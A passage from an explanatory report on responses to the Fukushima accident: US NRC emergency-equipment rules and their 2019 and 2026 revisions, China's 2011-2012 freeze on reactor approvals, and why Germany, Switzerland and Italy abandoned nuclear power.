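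After Fukushima, the NRC ordered every plant to have a reliable way to read the water level in its fuel pool from somewhere else. In an accident, smoke, darkness, damage and radiation could keep people away from the pool for long periods.

### How the portable equipment works

The order on emergency equipment had the widest effect. It required each plant to be able to cool the fuel in its reactors and pools, and keep its containment intact, indefinitely without its permanently installed AC power sources. The task force had suggested fixed periods instead. A plant would have to cope for eight hours at first, twice as long as most American reactors' batteries could last, and then for 72 hours with extra equipment and training. Its owner would also have to arrange in advance for supplies from elsewhere.

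The industry called its answer FLEX, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies". In the first stage after the power fails, the crew relies on what is already in the building. Steam from the reactor or steam generators can drive a pump without electricity, and the crew switches off equipment it can spare to make the batteries last longer.

Before the batteries run down, staff fetch portable diesel generators and pumps from storage on the site. They plug the generators into prepared connections to recharge the batteries, and run hoses from a water source to fittings that feed the reactor's cooling system and the fuel pool. Each site keeps at least one more set of the main equipment than it has reactors. For longer emergencies, the industry set up two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, where it keeps larger generators and pumps that it aims to deliver to any plant within about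 24 hours.

This approach doesn't require predicting what will go wrong. A generator on a trailer is useful whether a flood, an earthquake or a storm cut the power. FLEX is also much cheaper than a French "hardened core", but it depends heavily on people. Staff may have to clear debris, move heavy machines and connect hoses in the dark, at several reactors at once, before the fuel overheats. The equipment also has to survive whatever disabled the rest of the plant.

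The industry put its total spending on post-Fukushima improvements, including the portable equipment, at about $4 billion. That is very roughly $40 million per reactor, near the lower end of the European Commission's estimate for reactors in the EU. Most of the improvements were in place by the end of 2016, the year Jaczko had named.

### The rule that lost its flood protection

The NRC still had to turn its orders into a permanent rule. Meanwhile, plant operators were submitting the new flood and earthquake estimates it had requested in 2012, some of which were higher than the levels used in the plants' designs. In November 2015 the agency proposed a rule that covered both. Operators would have to keep the portable equipment and give it "reasonable protection" against the re-evaluated hazards. They would also need an integrated plan for responding to events beyond the design basis, with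 requirements for staffing, communications and drills.

On 24 January 2019 the commissioners approved a much shorter rule by three votes to two. Svinicki, by then the chairman, voted for it with Annie Caputo and David Wright, while Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. The rule, section 50.155 of the NRC's regulations, kept the requirements for portable equipment, fuel-pool gauges and training. It left staffing, communications and drills to guidance. Owners had to protect the equipment only against natural events as severe as those the plant's original designers had assumed. If the designers had assumed a five-metre flood and new calculations pointed to seven, the owner could still store the emergency pumps in a place that was safe only up to five metres.

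The majority relied on the backfit rule, according to the Commission secretary's record of its reasoning, *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2019). It held that the 2012 orders already provided adequate protection and that nothing learned since had changed that. Any further requirement therefore had to bring a substantial gain in safety that justified its cost, and the majority found no basis for concluding that the dropped provisions would do so. The NRC could still change a plant's licence if the plant's new flood or earthquake figure showed a serious weakness.

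The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), the published version of the rule, argues that a higher flood estimate from modern methods is not necessarily evidence that an old plant faces a greater danger than its designers thought. Those methods were meant for choosing and licensing new sites, and they include deliberately cautious assumptions. In 2015 the commissioners had already told the staff to use more realistic ones. The agency also argued that detailed requirements could discourage owners from finding better solutions for their own sites.

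Baran criticized the decision as a "complete U-turn" in a letter to two senators, which the NRC (2019) released. He wrote that before the final vote, the commissioners had repeatedly and unanimously found that adequate protection required updated standards that reflected the new hazards. If that finding stood, cost was irrelevant. He argued that emergency equipment improves safety only if it works when needed, and that licensing changes at individual plants had never been meant to replace a national rule. He added that most of the earlier flood estimates were decades old and that climate change would make some of them less reliable.

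He also said that no one commenting on the proposal had questioned the need to protect the equipment against the new hazards. The NRC's account of the comments mostly supports this. Some commenters asked for methods that took account of risk, and for the requirement to move to a different paragraph that would give plants more freedom in how they met it. The majority of commissioners agreed that owners should have more flexibility, but provided it by removing the requirement.

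Baran's main objection is hard to answer. Plants have this equipment for events beyond the design basis, but the rule guarantees its protection only up to the design basis. It therefore doesn't ensure that the pumps would survive a flood higher than the designers expected, when the crew would need them most. Owners may have protected them better anyway, and the NRC could order improvements at particular plants. Baran did overstate his case when he called the recalculated figures the "actual" hazards, since they are estimates with safety margins built in.

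This uncomfortably resembles Fukushima, where TEPCO also had newer flood calculations that no rule required it to act on. But the US regulator had demanded the calculations and received the results, so it knew what they showed. It could decide for each plant whether to act on them.

The NRC estimated that the rule would cost about $110,000 per site and $7.2 million in total. That covered only checking existing arrangements against the new text and updating the paperwork. It excluded the equipment, which owners had already bought under the 2012 orders.

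### The rewrite of 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The NRC had nine months to publish its proposals and eighteen to finish, by 23 November 2026, according to its *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. In March 2026 the agency listed more than two dozen rulemakings, on subjects from microreactors to radiation limits. NRC officials said that month that they were on target, Nuclear News' *NRC news* reported.

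The largest reactor proposal came out on 1 July 2026, more than four months after the deadline for proposals. The NRC (2026) called it the most comprehensive modernisation of reactor licensing in decades, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, said it "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The proposal would let some construction begin earlier, lengthen the terms of renewed licences, and give owners more freedom to use risk calculations instead of fixed requirements. The NRC expects these changes to save the agency and the industry a total of $1.86 billion, before discounting. In a letter the NRC published, a committee that reviewed the draft supported it "at a high level" but had detailed comments.

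In *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC proposes to define "beyond design basis event" in its main reactor regulations for the first time. The task force's first recommendation had sought a formal category for such events so that the NRC could require more protection against them. The agency now wants one largely so that it can regulate rare events more lightly than those within the design basis, and avoid "unnecessary conservatism" in safety assessments. Under the new definitions, a company could leave an event out of its analysis if it found the event not credible and no specific regulation covered it. Only future applicants would have to use the definitions, though existing plants could choose to.

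Much depends on how people decide which events are credible, as Japan's misjudged earthquake risk had shown. The NRC's draft guidance would sort events partly by their expected frequency. This is reasonable for equipment failures with plenty of data, but the record of extreme natural events is often much shorter than the interval between disasters.

The task force's last recommendation was for inspectors to pay more attention to defence in depth. In 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved the largest revision of the inspection programme since it began in 2000, and the law firm Morgan Lewis puts the reduction in resources for safety inspections at about 38%. The NRC will have less chance to notice whether portable pumps still start and staff still know how to connect them, though fewer inspections need not mean worse ones if inspectors concentrate on the greatest risks.

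None of this shows that the NRC has abolished section 50.155, its post-Fukushima rule on emergency equipment. In March 2026, after the agency had completed its main rule on expiry dates, its *Section 7. Fukushima Issues* still described section 50.155 without mentioning any repeal. The American Nuclear Society's report *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* listed section 50.150 among the regulations chosen to expire, but that is a separate rule, which requires designers of new reactors to assess the effect of an airliner crash.

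The July proposal would probably leave Section 50.155 alone too. The NRC says the new definitions would not change the treatment of severe events that specific regulations already cover, such as station blackout. That should include Section 50.155, which deals with a long station blackout, although the passage does not name it. The proposal would also change the rules on emergency planning, another of the task force's subjects, by offering plants of every type a more flexible approach.

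At the end of October, the NRC completed a rule that lets companies reuse safety evidence from government reactor projects when they apply for commercial licences. It was the first major change to reactor regulations the agency had finalised under the executive order, according to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026), on the industrial safety site ISSSource. The July package was therefore still a proposal less than four weeks before the deadline, and section 50.155 was almost certainly still in force.

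The NRC announced a second broad proposal in September. It would apply to existing plants as well as new ones and is meant to eliminate outdated requirements (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). It remains uncertain whether the proposal would change the rule on emergency equipment.

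## What did China freeze, and for how long?

On 16 March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident began, China's government suspended approvals of new nuclear plants. No other major nuclear country did the same, and the United States never stopped licensing reactors. China's operating reactors kept running, and construction continued on more than two dozen others. The suspension lasted 19 months, though some accounts say a year, and the government approved no more reactors until nearly four years after the suspension began.

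### What stopped and what carried on

Five days after the tsunami, Premier Wen Jiabao chaired a meeting of the State Council, China's cabinet. The council gave four orders, according to China's national report to an international meeting on nuclear safety (People's Republic of China, 2012). Officials had to inspect every nuclear facility, and operators had to tighten their management of running plants. Reviewers had to assess each plant under construction against the most advanced standards, and builders had to stop immediately if it fell short. The council also suspended approvals of new projects until it had approved a national plan for nuclear safety.

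The English and Chinese versions of that last order differ. Beijing Review's *China Suspends Approvals for New Nuclear Plants* (2011) reports that all new plants, "including pre-construction works", should be suspended. In the Chinese text, published in Xinhua's *国务院决定：立即全面安全检查我国核设施* (2011), the council suspended only the approvals, including those for projects where preliminary work had begun. The Chinese wording is more reliable, and the later national report matches it. That same day, before the inspections had started, the council also announced that every operating reactor was safe.

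The council held back four approved reactors that were not yet under construction: Fuqing 4, 5 and 6 and Yangjiang 4. A demonstration gas-cooled reactor at Shidaowan, where builders were ready to pour the first concrete, also had to wait, according to World Nuclear News' *Three Chinese reactor projects underway*. Work continued on reactors already under construction. Caixin's *China Punches Pause Button for Nuclear Power* (2011), published nine days after the decision, described the industry as chilled but "by no means froze".

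Sources disagree on how many reactors China had under construction in March 2011. World Nuclear News gives 25. Physics Today's *China suspends approval of new nuclear power plants* (2011), which summarises a BBC story, gives 27, and 13 in operation. In April 2012 the government counted 26 under construction and 15 in operation. Two reactors had started up since the accident, so the number under construction in March 2011 was probably about 28, unless builders began others during the freeze.

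The number of reactors delayed is a better measure of the freeze. In the summer of 2012, Yu Zusheng, an expert at the State Nuclear Power Technology Corporation, said that five reactors had approval but were not yet under construction, and another 16 had only preliminary permission. Those 21 reactors had a combined capacity of about 22 GW, compared with about 29 GW for the 26 under construction, according to Huanqiu's *专家解读《核安全规划》*. The freeze therefore delayed about three-quarters as much capacity as it allowed to continue. Stopping work on the 26 would have been expensive, because owners typically borrowed about 80% of a plant's cost from banks and repaid the loans by selling its electricity.

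### The conditions for lifting the freeze

*China's Nuclear Energy Industry, One Year After Fukushima*, a blog post from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists four things the government had to do before it would restart approvals: inspect all nuclear facilities, make the approval process stricter, adopt a national safety plan, and revise its development plan, which set how much nuclear power to build. The order of 16 March made the freeze depend only on the safety plan, but in practice the State Council also waited for the development plan.

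The environment ministry, which houses the nuclear safety regulator, ran the inspections with the national energy and earthquake agencies. As in Europe, operators assessed themselves first. Officials then questioned them, visited the plants, interviewed staff and passed the results to experts. The inspections covered eleven subjects, including floods, earthquakes, station blackout and emergency planning. The methods listed in China's report do not include a European-style review by foreign regulators.

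The inspectors concluded that the plants met the rules in force when they received their licences, and "basically" met current rules and the latest IAEA standards. But some operating plants had not finished their guidelines for a severe accident, and others had too little training in using theirs. Some plants fell short of new standards on flood protection, and China had a "relatively weak foundation" in assessing tsunamis, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear approvals get closer in China* reported.

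*China moves to strengthen nuclear safety standards*, a post by Li, Portner and Xu for the American environmental group NRDC, sets out the timetable for repairs. By the end of 2012, operators had to waterproof doors and cable openings and obtain mobile generators and pumps. They had another year to strengthen flood defences, reassess earthquake and tsunami risks, and plan for accidents at several reactors at once. By 2015 they had to calculate the probability of accidents with external causes. The regulator also told operators of working plants to determine how they would cope with events more severe than the plants were designed to withstand, much as the stress tests had required.

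The safety plan put the cost of improvements at 80 billion yuan ($13 billion) for 41 reactors, according to *Nuclear Power in China*, a country profile by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. That is more than $300 million per reactor, well above the European and American figures. The total probably includes other work, since the plan also covered radioactive pollution.

Passing the inspections did not end the freeze. By the end of 2011 the regulator had sent the State Council its inspection report and a draft of the safety plan. On 8 February 2012 the council approved neither and asked for changes, according to the Belfer Center, which called the outcome surprising. World Nuclear News reported more mildly that the council heard an interim report and arranged for further examination and corrective measures.

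The council's refusal to accept a favourable report is the best evidence that the review was more than a formality. Many Chinese experts took the refusal as a sign of commitment to safety. It may also have reflected disagreement about how much to build, since the industry was still lobbying for a higher target and the revised development plan was not ready.

At the end of May the council gave the safety plan preliminary approval, and in June the regulator published the plan and the inspection report for public comment. Yu considered the freeze only half lifted then, because the council still had to approve two more documents. The council approved the final safety plan in October. On 24 October it approved the other two documents, a plan for the safety of nuclear power plants and the revised development plan, and ended the freeze.

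The development plan that followed the freeze raised the official target for nuclear capacity. It called for 58 GW in operation by 2020, up from the 40 GW target set in 2007, with another 30 GW under construction. The new target was still lower than the 80 GW by 2020 that many industry experts had suggested, as Jiang and Wu (2012) noted in *Nuclear program will bring more power*.

### Nine months, 19 months or four years

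The length of the freeze depends on what one counts.

| Event | Date | Time since 16 March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections finished | December 2011 | 9 months |
| Formal freeze lifted | 24 October 2012 | 19 months |
| First new reactors approved (Hongyanhe 5 and 6) | 17 February 2015 | 3 years and 11 months |

Sources give different dates for the inspections because the work had several stages. In August 2011 World Nuclear News' *Chinese safety checks* reported that the authorities had completed an initial survey of the operating plants. The World Nuclear Association writes that inspectors finished at those plants within three months and at plants under construction by October, while the Belfer Center says they had finished at both by August. The government's figure of nine months includes the expert review and the proposals for improvements. Some reports give 14 months, which includes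 the time up to the council's preliminary approval in May 2012.

Construction of reactors that already had approval could start before 2015. Builders poured the first concrete at Fuqing 4 and Yangjiang 4 in late 2012, and construction at Shidaowan began soon after the freeze ended. But China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) had chosen a newer design for its Fuqing 5 and 6 reactors and did not expect to start building the first until 2014.

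The government was free to approve new reactors from October 2012 but took another 28 months to approve any. That delay explains why sources seem to disagree about when approvals resumed. The World Nuclear Association dates their return to October 2012, while World Nuclear News' *China resumes new reactor approvals* describes Hongyanhe 5 and 6, in Liaoning province, as the first approval in four years. After that approval, the developer, China General Nuclear (CGN), still needed construction permits from the safety regulator.

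### Fewer reactors, and only newer designs

Under the terms of the restart, the government would approve only a "small number" of projects each year during the five-year plan that ran to 2015, all on the coast and all with "Generation III" designs, according to World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy*. The limit on approvals was a sharp slowdown. Builders had started nine reactors in 2009 and ten in 2010, and before the accident some energy officials had spoken of as many as 40 projects between 2011 and 2015, according to Lan's *China to resume construction of nuclear plants* (2012).

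Generation III is a loose label for designs, such as the AP1000 that the NRC licensed at Vogtle, that are markedly safer than most reactors now in use. The safety plan required a new reactor's calculated chance of severe core damage to be below 1 in 100,000 per year, and its chance of a large radioactive release to be below 1 in a million per year. A fleet of 100 reactors at the first limit would suffer severe core damage about once every 1,000 years on average. Yu put the AP1000's risk of core damage at about 1 in 2 million per year, about one-twentieth of the limit.

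China had been building the CPR-1000 in bulk, a design that CGN had developed from French reactors of the 1980s. Its calculated risk was 1 in 100,000, right at the limit. As with the NRC's recent proposals, such risk figures depend on which disasters the analysts consider credible. At the end of 2010 the industry was likely to build 57 CPR-1000s, but the government approved no more of them after Fukushima.

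The rule covered only new approvals, so builders finished the CPR-1000s already under construction and started Fuqing 4 and Yangjiang 4, also CPR-1000s, after the freeze. By 2014 government-backed research had raised the design's safety to the level required for Generation III, according to the World Nuclear Association. World Nuclear News' *Approval for four new Chinese reactors* reported that the State Council later approved two reactors at Tianwan using CGN's successor design, the ACPR1000. CGN therefore responded to the rule by improving its older technology instead of starting again.

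The council had received much of this advice before Fukushima made it far harder to ignore. In January 2011 its research office recommended that it limit the CPR-1000, prioritize Generation III designs, and aim for no more than 70 GW in operation by 2020, to avoid straining suppliers' quality control.

### The inland plants

The third term, which limited new plants to coastal sites, has lasted longest. At least seven inland provinces had applied for nuclear plants before the accident. The most advanced projects were Taohuajiang in Hunan, Xianning in Hubei and Pengze in Jiangxi, each with four AP1000s planned. The AP1000 was the kind of reactor the government now wanted, so the obstacle was the inland location.

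An inland site is in no danger from a tsunami, but its cooling towers evaporate a lot of river water. After Fukushima, people worried that inland plants could worsen droughts and that an accident could pollute a river. The October 2012 decision ruled out inland plants before 2015. Jiang (2012) reports in *Inland projects suspended in wake of Fukushima* that CNNC had already moved major equipment and staff from Taohuajiang to a coastal project in Liaoning.

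The ban on inland plants was supposed to last until 2015, but it did not end then. An energy strategy published in 2014 called for feasibility studies of inland plants, and the 2016 five-year plan called for "active preparatory work", but no inland plant appears to have won approval since. The five sites in Nuclear Engineering International's *China approves 10 new reactors*, which covers the 2025 approvals, are all on the coast. The eight reactors approved in July 2026 are all in coastal provinces, according to China Economic Review's *China approves eight new nuclear reactors* (2026).

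### Was the regulator independent?

The inspectors also concluded that supervision by the safety regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA), was "independent and effective", although the NNSA had led the inspections itself. In the same report, China listed the regulator's independence among the areas it needed to improve.

In *China's Nuclear Crossroads*, a commentary in The Diplomat, Tu (2012) called safety oversight one of the industry's weakest links. The safety regulator, the NNSA, belonged to the environment ministry, which had far less power than the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that oversaw nuclear development. The ministry had also publicly supported more nuclear power right after the accident.

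Tu wanted the freeze to continue until China had experience running the advanced reactors it was still building, because any flaw in those untested designs might otherwise spread through the whole fleet. This is a serious objection to the Generation III rule, since a design can look much safer on paper before anyone has operated it. But the wait would have been long, because China's first four AP1000s were not complete until 2018.

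Li and colleagues wanted a separate nuclear safety commission, directly under the State Council or the legislature, with its own budget and staff. The State Council's research office had made a similar recommendation in January 2011. It had also warned that the NNSA had only about 1,000 staff and would need more than four times as many by 2020. *The struggle for safe nuclear expansion in China* (Xu, 2014) also lists a shortage of qualified regulators among the industry's problems.

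The government gave the NNSA more people and money and replaced its single nuclear safety department with three. But it left the regulator inside the environment ministry, where it remains.

The best evidence in the NNSA's favour comes from the IAEA, which sent teams to review it in 2010, 2016 and 2025. The first team expressed confidence in the regulatory system. The second found that China had carried out most of the earlier recommendations, but urged it to pass a nuclear safety law that would ensure the regulator's independence. The third found significant progress and advised that staffing should keep pace with the industry. These reviews are evidence that the NNSA is competent, but a team visiting for about two weeks can learn much less about whether it could refuse a project that the State Council wanted.

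There are reasons to doubt that it could. In April 2019 the head of the NNSA, Liu Hua, announced that construction would begin on several new nuclear projects that year, as Sixth Tone's *China to Resume Approving Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) reported. An energy ministry would normally make such an announcement. And in February 2012 the cabinet prolonged the freeze after the regulator had submitted a favourable report.

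### Approvals since the freeze

Approvals remained rare for years after the freeze. China approved only 11 reactors in the eight years after 2011, according to Xinmin Weekly's *核电回春* (2024). Diao's *核电建设在安全保障中有序推进* (2025) counts six years without approvals between 2011 and 2018, including a second gap long after the formal freeze had ended. The State Council then approved four reactors in 2019, four in 2020, five in 2021, and ten or eleven every year from 2022 to 2025.

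On 31 July 2026 the State Council approved eight more reactors. Six are Hualong Ones, a Chinese Generation III design, two each at Jinqimen in Zhejiang, Taipingling in Guangdong and Zhuanghe in Liaoning. The other two are Guohe Ones, a larger Chinese design derived from the AP1000, at Laiyang in Shandong. The four at Jinqimen and Taipingling will demonstrate an updated version of the Hualong One, according to World Nuclear News' *China approves construction of eight more reactors*. The council told the companies to build and run the reactors to the highest global standards and to ensure "absolute safety", a goal it had also set on 16 March 2011.

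The eight will cost more than 160 billion yuan ($24 billion) and bring the number approved since 2022 to 49, according to *China Approves Eight New Nuclear Reactors Worth USD24 Billion* (Lin, 2026). China now approves roughly ten reactors a year, about as many as it was starting to build each year just before Fukushima. It has dropped the "small number" rule but still prefers newer designs and coastal sites. The government wants 110 GW in operation by 2030, up from about 62 GW at the end of 2025, though it has missed earlier targets.

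## Why did these countries resume when Germany, Switzerland and Italy did not?

Germany first responded much as China did. Within days of the tsunami, its government shut down some reactors for a fixed period and asked experts to check the whole fleet. By July 2011, parliament had passed laws to close every reactor. Yet no regulator in the European stress tests, including Germany's, found a technical reason to close any reactor. So a safety review alone does not determine whether a country keeps nuclear power. Researchers have tested several other explanations, but each fails to explain what happened in at least one important country.

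### Two German commissions

Five months before the accident, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's 17 reactors by eight to 14 years. In March 2011 she imposed a three-month moratorium that stopped the seven oldest. Skea and colleagues count eight because they include Krümmel, another old reactor that was already out of service and never restarted.

Merkel then turned to two groups of advisers. The Reactor Safety Commission, a standing body of technical experts, reported in mid-May that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power. Its main reservation was that it could not confirm some of the oldest reactors would withstand an aircraft crash. This supported upgrading or closing a few reactors, but not closing the whole fleet.

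The second group was a new Ethics Commission, whose members included academics, clergy and former politicians. Merkel asked it whether Germany should be using nuclear power at all. It answered at the end of May that the country had less risky ways to make electricity and should give up nuclear power within a decade. The government took that advice, and the laws of June and July 2011 set a binding deadline of the end of 2022 for the phase-out.

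This largely restored an older policy. In 2000 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had agreed with the electricity companies that each reactor would close after 32 years of operation, but Merkel's extension had undone that agreement. In 2011, however, all the major parties supported the phase-out, so the companies could no longer hope for a reversal after the next election. The government postponed the final date only once, to get through the winter after Russia cut off most of its gas, and the last three reactors closed on 15 April 2023.

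Britain asked its experts only a technical question. Skea and colleagues point out that Mike Weightman's review examined safety arrangements, but not whether the country should rely on nuclear power. Engineers can judge whether a plant is safe enough to run, but not whether a country needs it. Still, politics probably influenced the choice of question more than the question influenced politics. When Merkel appointed the Ethics Commission, tens of thousands of people were already protesting and elections were close.

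### Switzerland and Italy

Switzerland had five reactors and plans to replace them. In an advisory ballot in February 2011, voters in the canton of Bern narrowly supported a new reactor there. In May the federal cabinet decided to build no replacements and let the existing reactors close at the end of their working lives, which it expected to happen by 2034. Swiss voters confirmed the policy in 2017 by approving a ban on new plants.

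Italy had no reactors to close. Its voters had rejected nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, after Chernobyl, but Silvio Berlusconi's government wanted to build new plants. Voters blocked that plan in a second referendum in June 2011, three months after Fukushima.

Fear of an accident was only part of the reason Italians voted against nuclear power. They voted on other questions the same day, including whether ministers could avoid prosecution, and the scandal-ridden Berlusconi lost all of them. Jeremy Gordon, a communications consultant to the energy industry, visited Milan shortly before the vote. Ten years after Fukushima, he recalled in Nuclear Engineering International hearing that Italians trusted their engineers to run a reactor but did not trust the people who would govern it.

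### Did the countries that stayed need nuclear power more?

Dependence on nuclear power does not by itself explain which governments kept their reactors. France, which got about three-quarters of its electricity from them, kept them. But Switzerland got 41% and Belgium 54%, and both decided to phase theirs out. China kept its reactors although they supplied less than 2% of its electricity.

In *The Global Political Aftershocks of the Fukushima-Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, Bratt (2012) tested this and other explanations. He compared five countries he classed as leaving nuclear power (Germany, Switzerland, Italy, Belgium and Japan) with 30 that were keeping or building reactors or had signed contracts for their first. Nuclear power supplied an average of 26% of electricity in the countries that were leaving and 20% in the others, the reverse of what the explanation predicts. The difference would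 have been larger if he had used figures from 2010, before Germany and Japan shut down much of their capacity.

Bratt's comparison of group averages is better for ruling out explanations than for proving them. He doesn't test whether the differences could be due to chance or whether one factor hides another, and one group has only five countries, so a single case can change its average a great deal.

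Dependence on imported fuel does not explain the difference any better. Skea and colleagues found that in 2009 Britain met about 80% of its energy needs from domestic sources, Germany about 40% and Japan less than 20%. By that measure Britain needed nuclear power least, yet it was the only one of the three clearly committed to building more.

Rising demand helps explain why China resumed. *Nuclear Power and China's Energy Future* (Boey, 2012) cites a forecast that the country's energy demand would roughly double between 2009 and 2030. Coal supplied about 80% of its electricity, and there were still shortages. The best sites for wind power were in the north and west, far from the coastal cities that used most of the electricity. Coal mining accidents also killed 47,676 miners between 2000 and 2010, so giving up reactors would not obviously have been safer. But the United States government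 also stayed with nuclear power, even though demand there was stagnant.

Countries also differed in how easily they could replace nuclear electricity. Germany belongs to a large European grid and already had a growing renewable industry. Its nuclear output fell by about 32 terawatt-hours in 2011, according to Skea and colleagues. Renewables replaced 60% of that and lower net exports covered the rest, though Germany still exported more electricity than it imported. Japan's grid has no connections to other countries, and its power companies had to buy a lot more gas. Good grid connections made it easier to leave nuclear power but did not make it likely, since France is as well connected as Germany and kept its reactors.

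### Were reactors under construction harder to abandon?

The ow, lenders and workforce of a half-built reactor have a reason to resist a phase-out. China, with 26 reactors under construction in 2012, is the clearest example. Bratt found an average of 1.9 reactors under construction in the countries that stayed with nuclear power and 0.4 in those that left it, but China alone accounts for nearly half of the first group's total. Britain stayed with nuclear power even though it had no reactors under construction.

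Some governments, including Taiwan's, have abandoned very expensive reactors. Spain stopped work on five in the 1980s, some of them more than 90% complete, according to *Abrupt Changes in Nuclear Power Development* (Mattsson, 2014), an undergraduate thesis at Lehigh University.

### Opponents with a party behind them

Mattsson asked why Three Mile Island and Chernobyl derailed nuclear programmes in some countries and not in others. She compared countries that were similar at the start but had different outcomes, so any other difference between them was a possible cause. One group was West Germany, France and Japan, which all had large programmes in the early 1980s. The other was Spain, South Korea and Ukraine, which had smaller programmes and were moving towards democracy.

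She concluded that programmes stalled where a national party adopted the anti-nuclear cause. Germany's Social Democrats did so in 1986, after Chernobyl. They lost the 1987 election but kept the policy, and began the phase-out after coming to power in 1998. In Spain, Basque nationalists had already made nuclear power a national issue in the 1970s. No major party took up the cause in France, and it stayed marginal in Japanese and South Korean politics.

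Spain and Ukraine both suspended construction. Spain's moratorium lasted twelve years and then became permanent law. Ukraine imposed one in 1990, while still part of the Soviet Union, and its newly independent government lifted it three years later despite strong public opposition. Ukraine's economy was collapsing and it could barely afford fuel, while Spain could pay for coal and gas plants. Mattsson therefore thinks that parties are less likely to turn against nuclear power in a poor country that depends on imported energy. She also thinks they are more likely to turn against it where regions have a lot of power, because local opponents have more ways to enter national politics.

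The thesis covers only six countries and was not written to explain Fukushima. It fits Germany's exit well, since Germany already had an old anti-nuclear plan and a strong Green party. Belgium also had an old phase-out law. But Swedish voters had supported a phase-out in 1980, and Sweden still kept its reactors after Fukushima. It also kept its right to replace them, though parliament had lifted the ban on replacements only the year before. The thesis's argument about regional power fits Switzerland but not Italy, a unitary state that relied heavily on imported energy. Canada, India and the United States are all federations, and all three kept nuclear power.

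Mattsson also challenges the idea that accidents simply show sensible governments how dangerous reactors are. She cites a 2010 Nuclear Energy Agency study listing 1,870 severe accidents in energy production, of which 1,221 involved coal and only one, Chernobyl, involved nuclear power. A government that wanted to minimise deaths would therefore have closed coal plants first. This is a strong argument against treating the German decision as a calculation of lives saved. But governments may reasonably worry about more than deaths, and this count leaves out harms such as the emptying of whole towns for years.

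### Elections, referendums and public opinion

Elections mattered in Germany. Baden-Württemberg, a conservative stronghold, voted two weeks after the accident, and Merkel's party lost power there to a coalition led by the Greens. Her party also feared that a pro-nuclear policy would rule out a future national coalition with the Greens. France had an election too, in 2012, and the winner, François Hollande, needed Green votes. He promised to reduce nuclear power's share of electricity, but the French reactor fleet kept running.

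All five countries that Bratt classed as leaving were full democracies. Chinese and Russian leaders faced no comparable risk of losing an election. Democracy seems to make an exit possible, but most democracies don't choose one. Eleven of the 30 countries that stayed had the same top rating for political freedom as the five that left.

Public opinion looks like a better explanation at first. In a May 2011 Ipsos poll of 24 countries, 62% of respondents opposed nuclear power, and about a quarter of all respondents said Fukushima had influenced their view. Bratt used the results for 20 countries that had reactors or firm plans to build them.

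| Country | Support for nuclear power, May 2011 | What the country did |
|---|---|---|
| India | 61% | Stayed |
| United States | 52% | Stayed |
| United Kingdom | 48% | Stayed |
| China | 42% | Stayed |
| Japan | 41% | Announced a phase-out, later dropped |
| Belgium | 39% | Announced a phase-out, later repealed |
| France | 34% | Stayed |
| Germany | 21% | Left |
| Italy | 19% | Rejected a return |
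| Mexico | 18% | Stayed |

Bratt's own figures cast doubt on his claim that public opinion was a good predictor of which countries would leave nuclear power. Support for it averaged 30% in the countries that were leaving and 39% in the others, but Germany and Italy account for the whole difference. Japan and Belgium, also in the leaving group, were close to the average of the countries that stayed. Mexico had the lowest support and kept its reactors. The survey was taken two months after the accident, so it can't show how much opinion had changed.

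Comparable figures from before the accident are scarce. In November 2008 the consulting firm Accenture found that 74% of people in 20 countries thought nuclear power would be important in meeting their country's future electricity needs, though people can think this and still dislike nuclear power. Skea and colleagues report that support in Britain had weakened by summer 2011, but 36% still favoured new reactors and 28% opposed them. Researchers had already described the British attitude as "reluctant acceptance".

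German opinion had turned against nuclear power before Fukushima. In 2010, 63% of Germans opposed Merkel's plan to extend the reactors' lives and only 25% supported it. According to Skea and colleagues, the accident changed general attitudes only slightly. They think it mattered more that many people who had never liked nuclear power had gradually stopped thinking it necessary. In 1991, 60% of Germans expected nuclear power to be one of the main energy sources in 30 years' time, but by 2004 only 26% did.

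Public opinion in Japan kept shifting after the accident. By March 2012, 70% of people wanted to reduce or end the use of nuclear power, although 48% would accept restarting reactors for short-term needs. In August 2012, nearly half of those who answered a government poll wanted no nuclear power by 2030. That year the government also had a group of citizens spend a weekend studying the options, and their support for ending nuclear power rose as they learned more. A later government restarted reactors despite this opposition.

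### Trust in the regulator

Skea and colleagues attribute much of the difference between Britain and Japan to institutions. The ministry that regulated Japanese reactors also promoted nuclear power, and it lost the public's trust after the accident. Britain's regulator had a reputation for independence, and Skea and colleagues think Weightman's quick review helped prevent a decisive turn in public opinion.

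Germany is a counterexample because it gave up nuclear power despite having independent regulators. In a table comparing the three countries, Skea and colleagues themselves rate Germany's regulators, like Britain's, as highly independent, and Germany's safety experts reported at about the same time as Weightman. China, meanwhile, kept nuclear power despite doubts about its regulator's independence. A trusted regulator probably helps a government that wants to continue, but it can't do much to change the mind of one that has decided to stop.

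In the same table, Skea and colleagues rate the three countries on nine other points, including the strength of the anti-nuclear movement and the availability of alternatives, but they call these ratings subjective. Some ratings also seem to describe the outcome instead of its cause. For instance, Japan gets a "yes" for having phase-out plans, but before the accident it was planning to expand nuclear power.

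Bratt's list of factors has a similar weakness. It includes the accident's location and severity, and he argues that the absence of radiation deaths helps to explain why so few countries gave up nuclear power. That may be true, but the severity was the same for everyone, so it can't explain why Germany and France responded differently. Distance from Japan doesn't explain the differences between countries either. The NEA found that public distrust had clearly increased in East and Southeast Asia, yet China and South Korea, two of Japan's closest neighbours, kept their long-term plans.

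### Focusing events

Political scientists call an accident like Fukushima a "focusing event". Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea in the 1990s, defined it as a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. His idea builds on John Kingdon's theory that a policy changes when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political moment coincide. Kingdon called this a "policy window". It usually closes quickly, so officials have no time to invent a new policy and tend to use one that somebody has already prepared.

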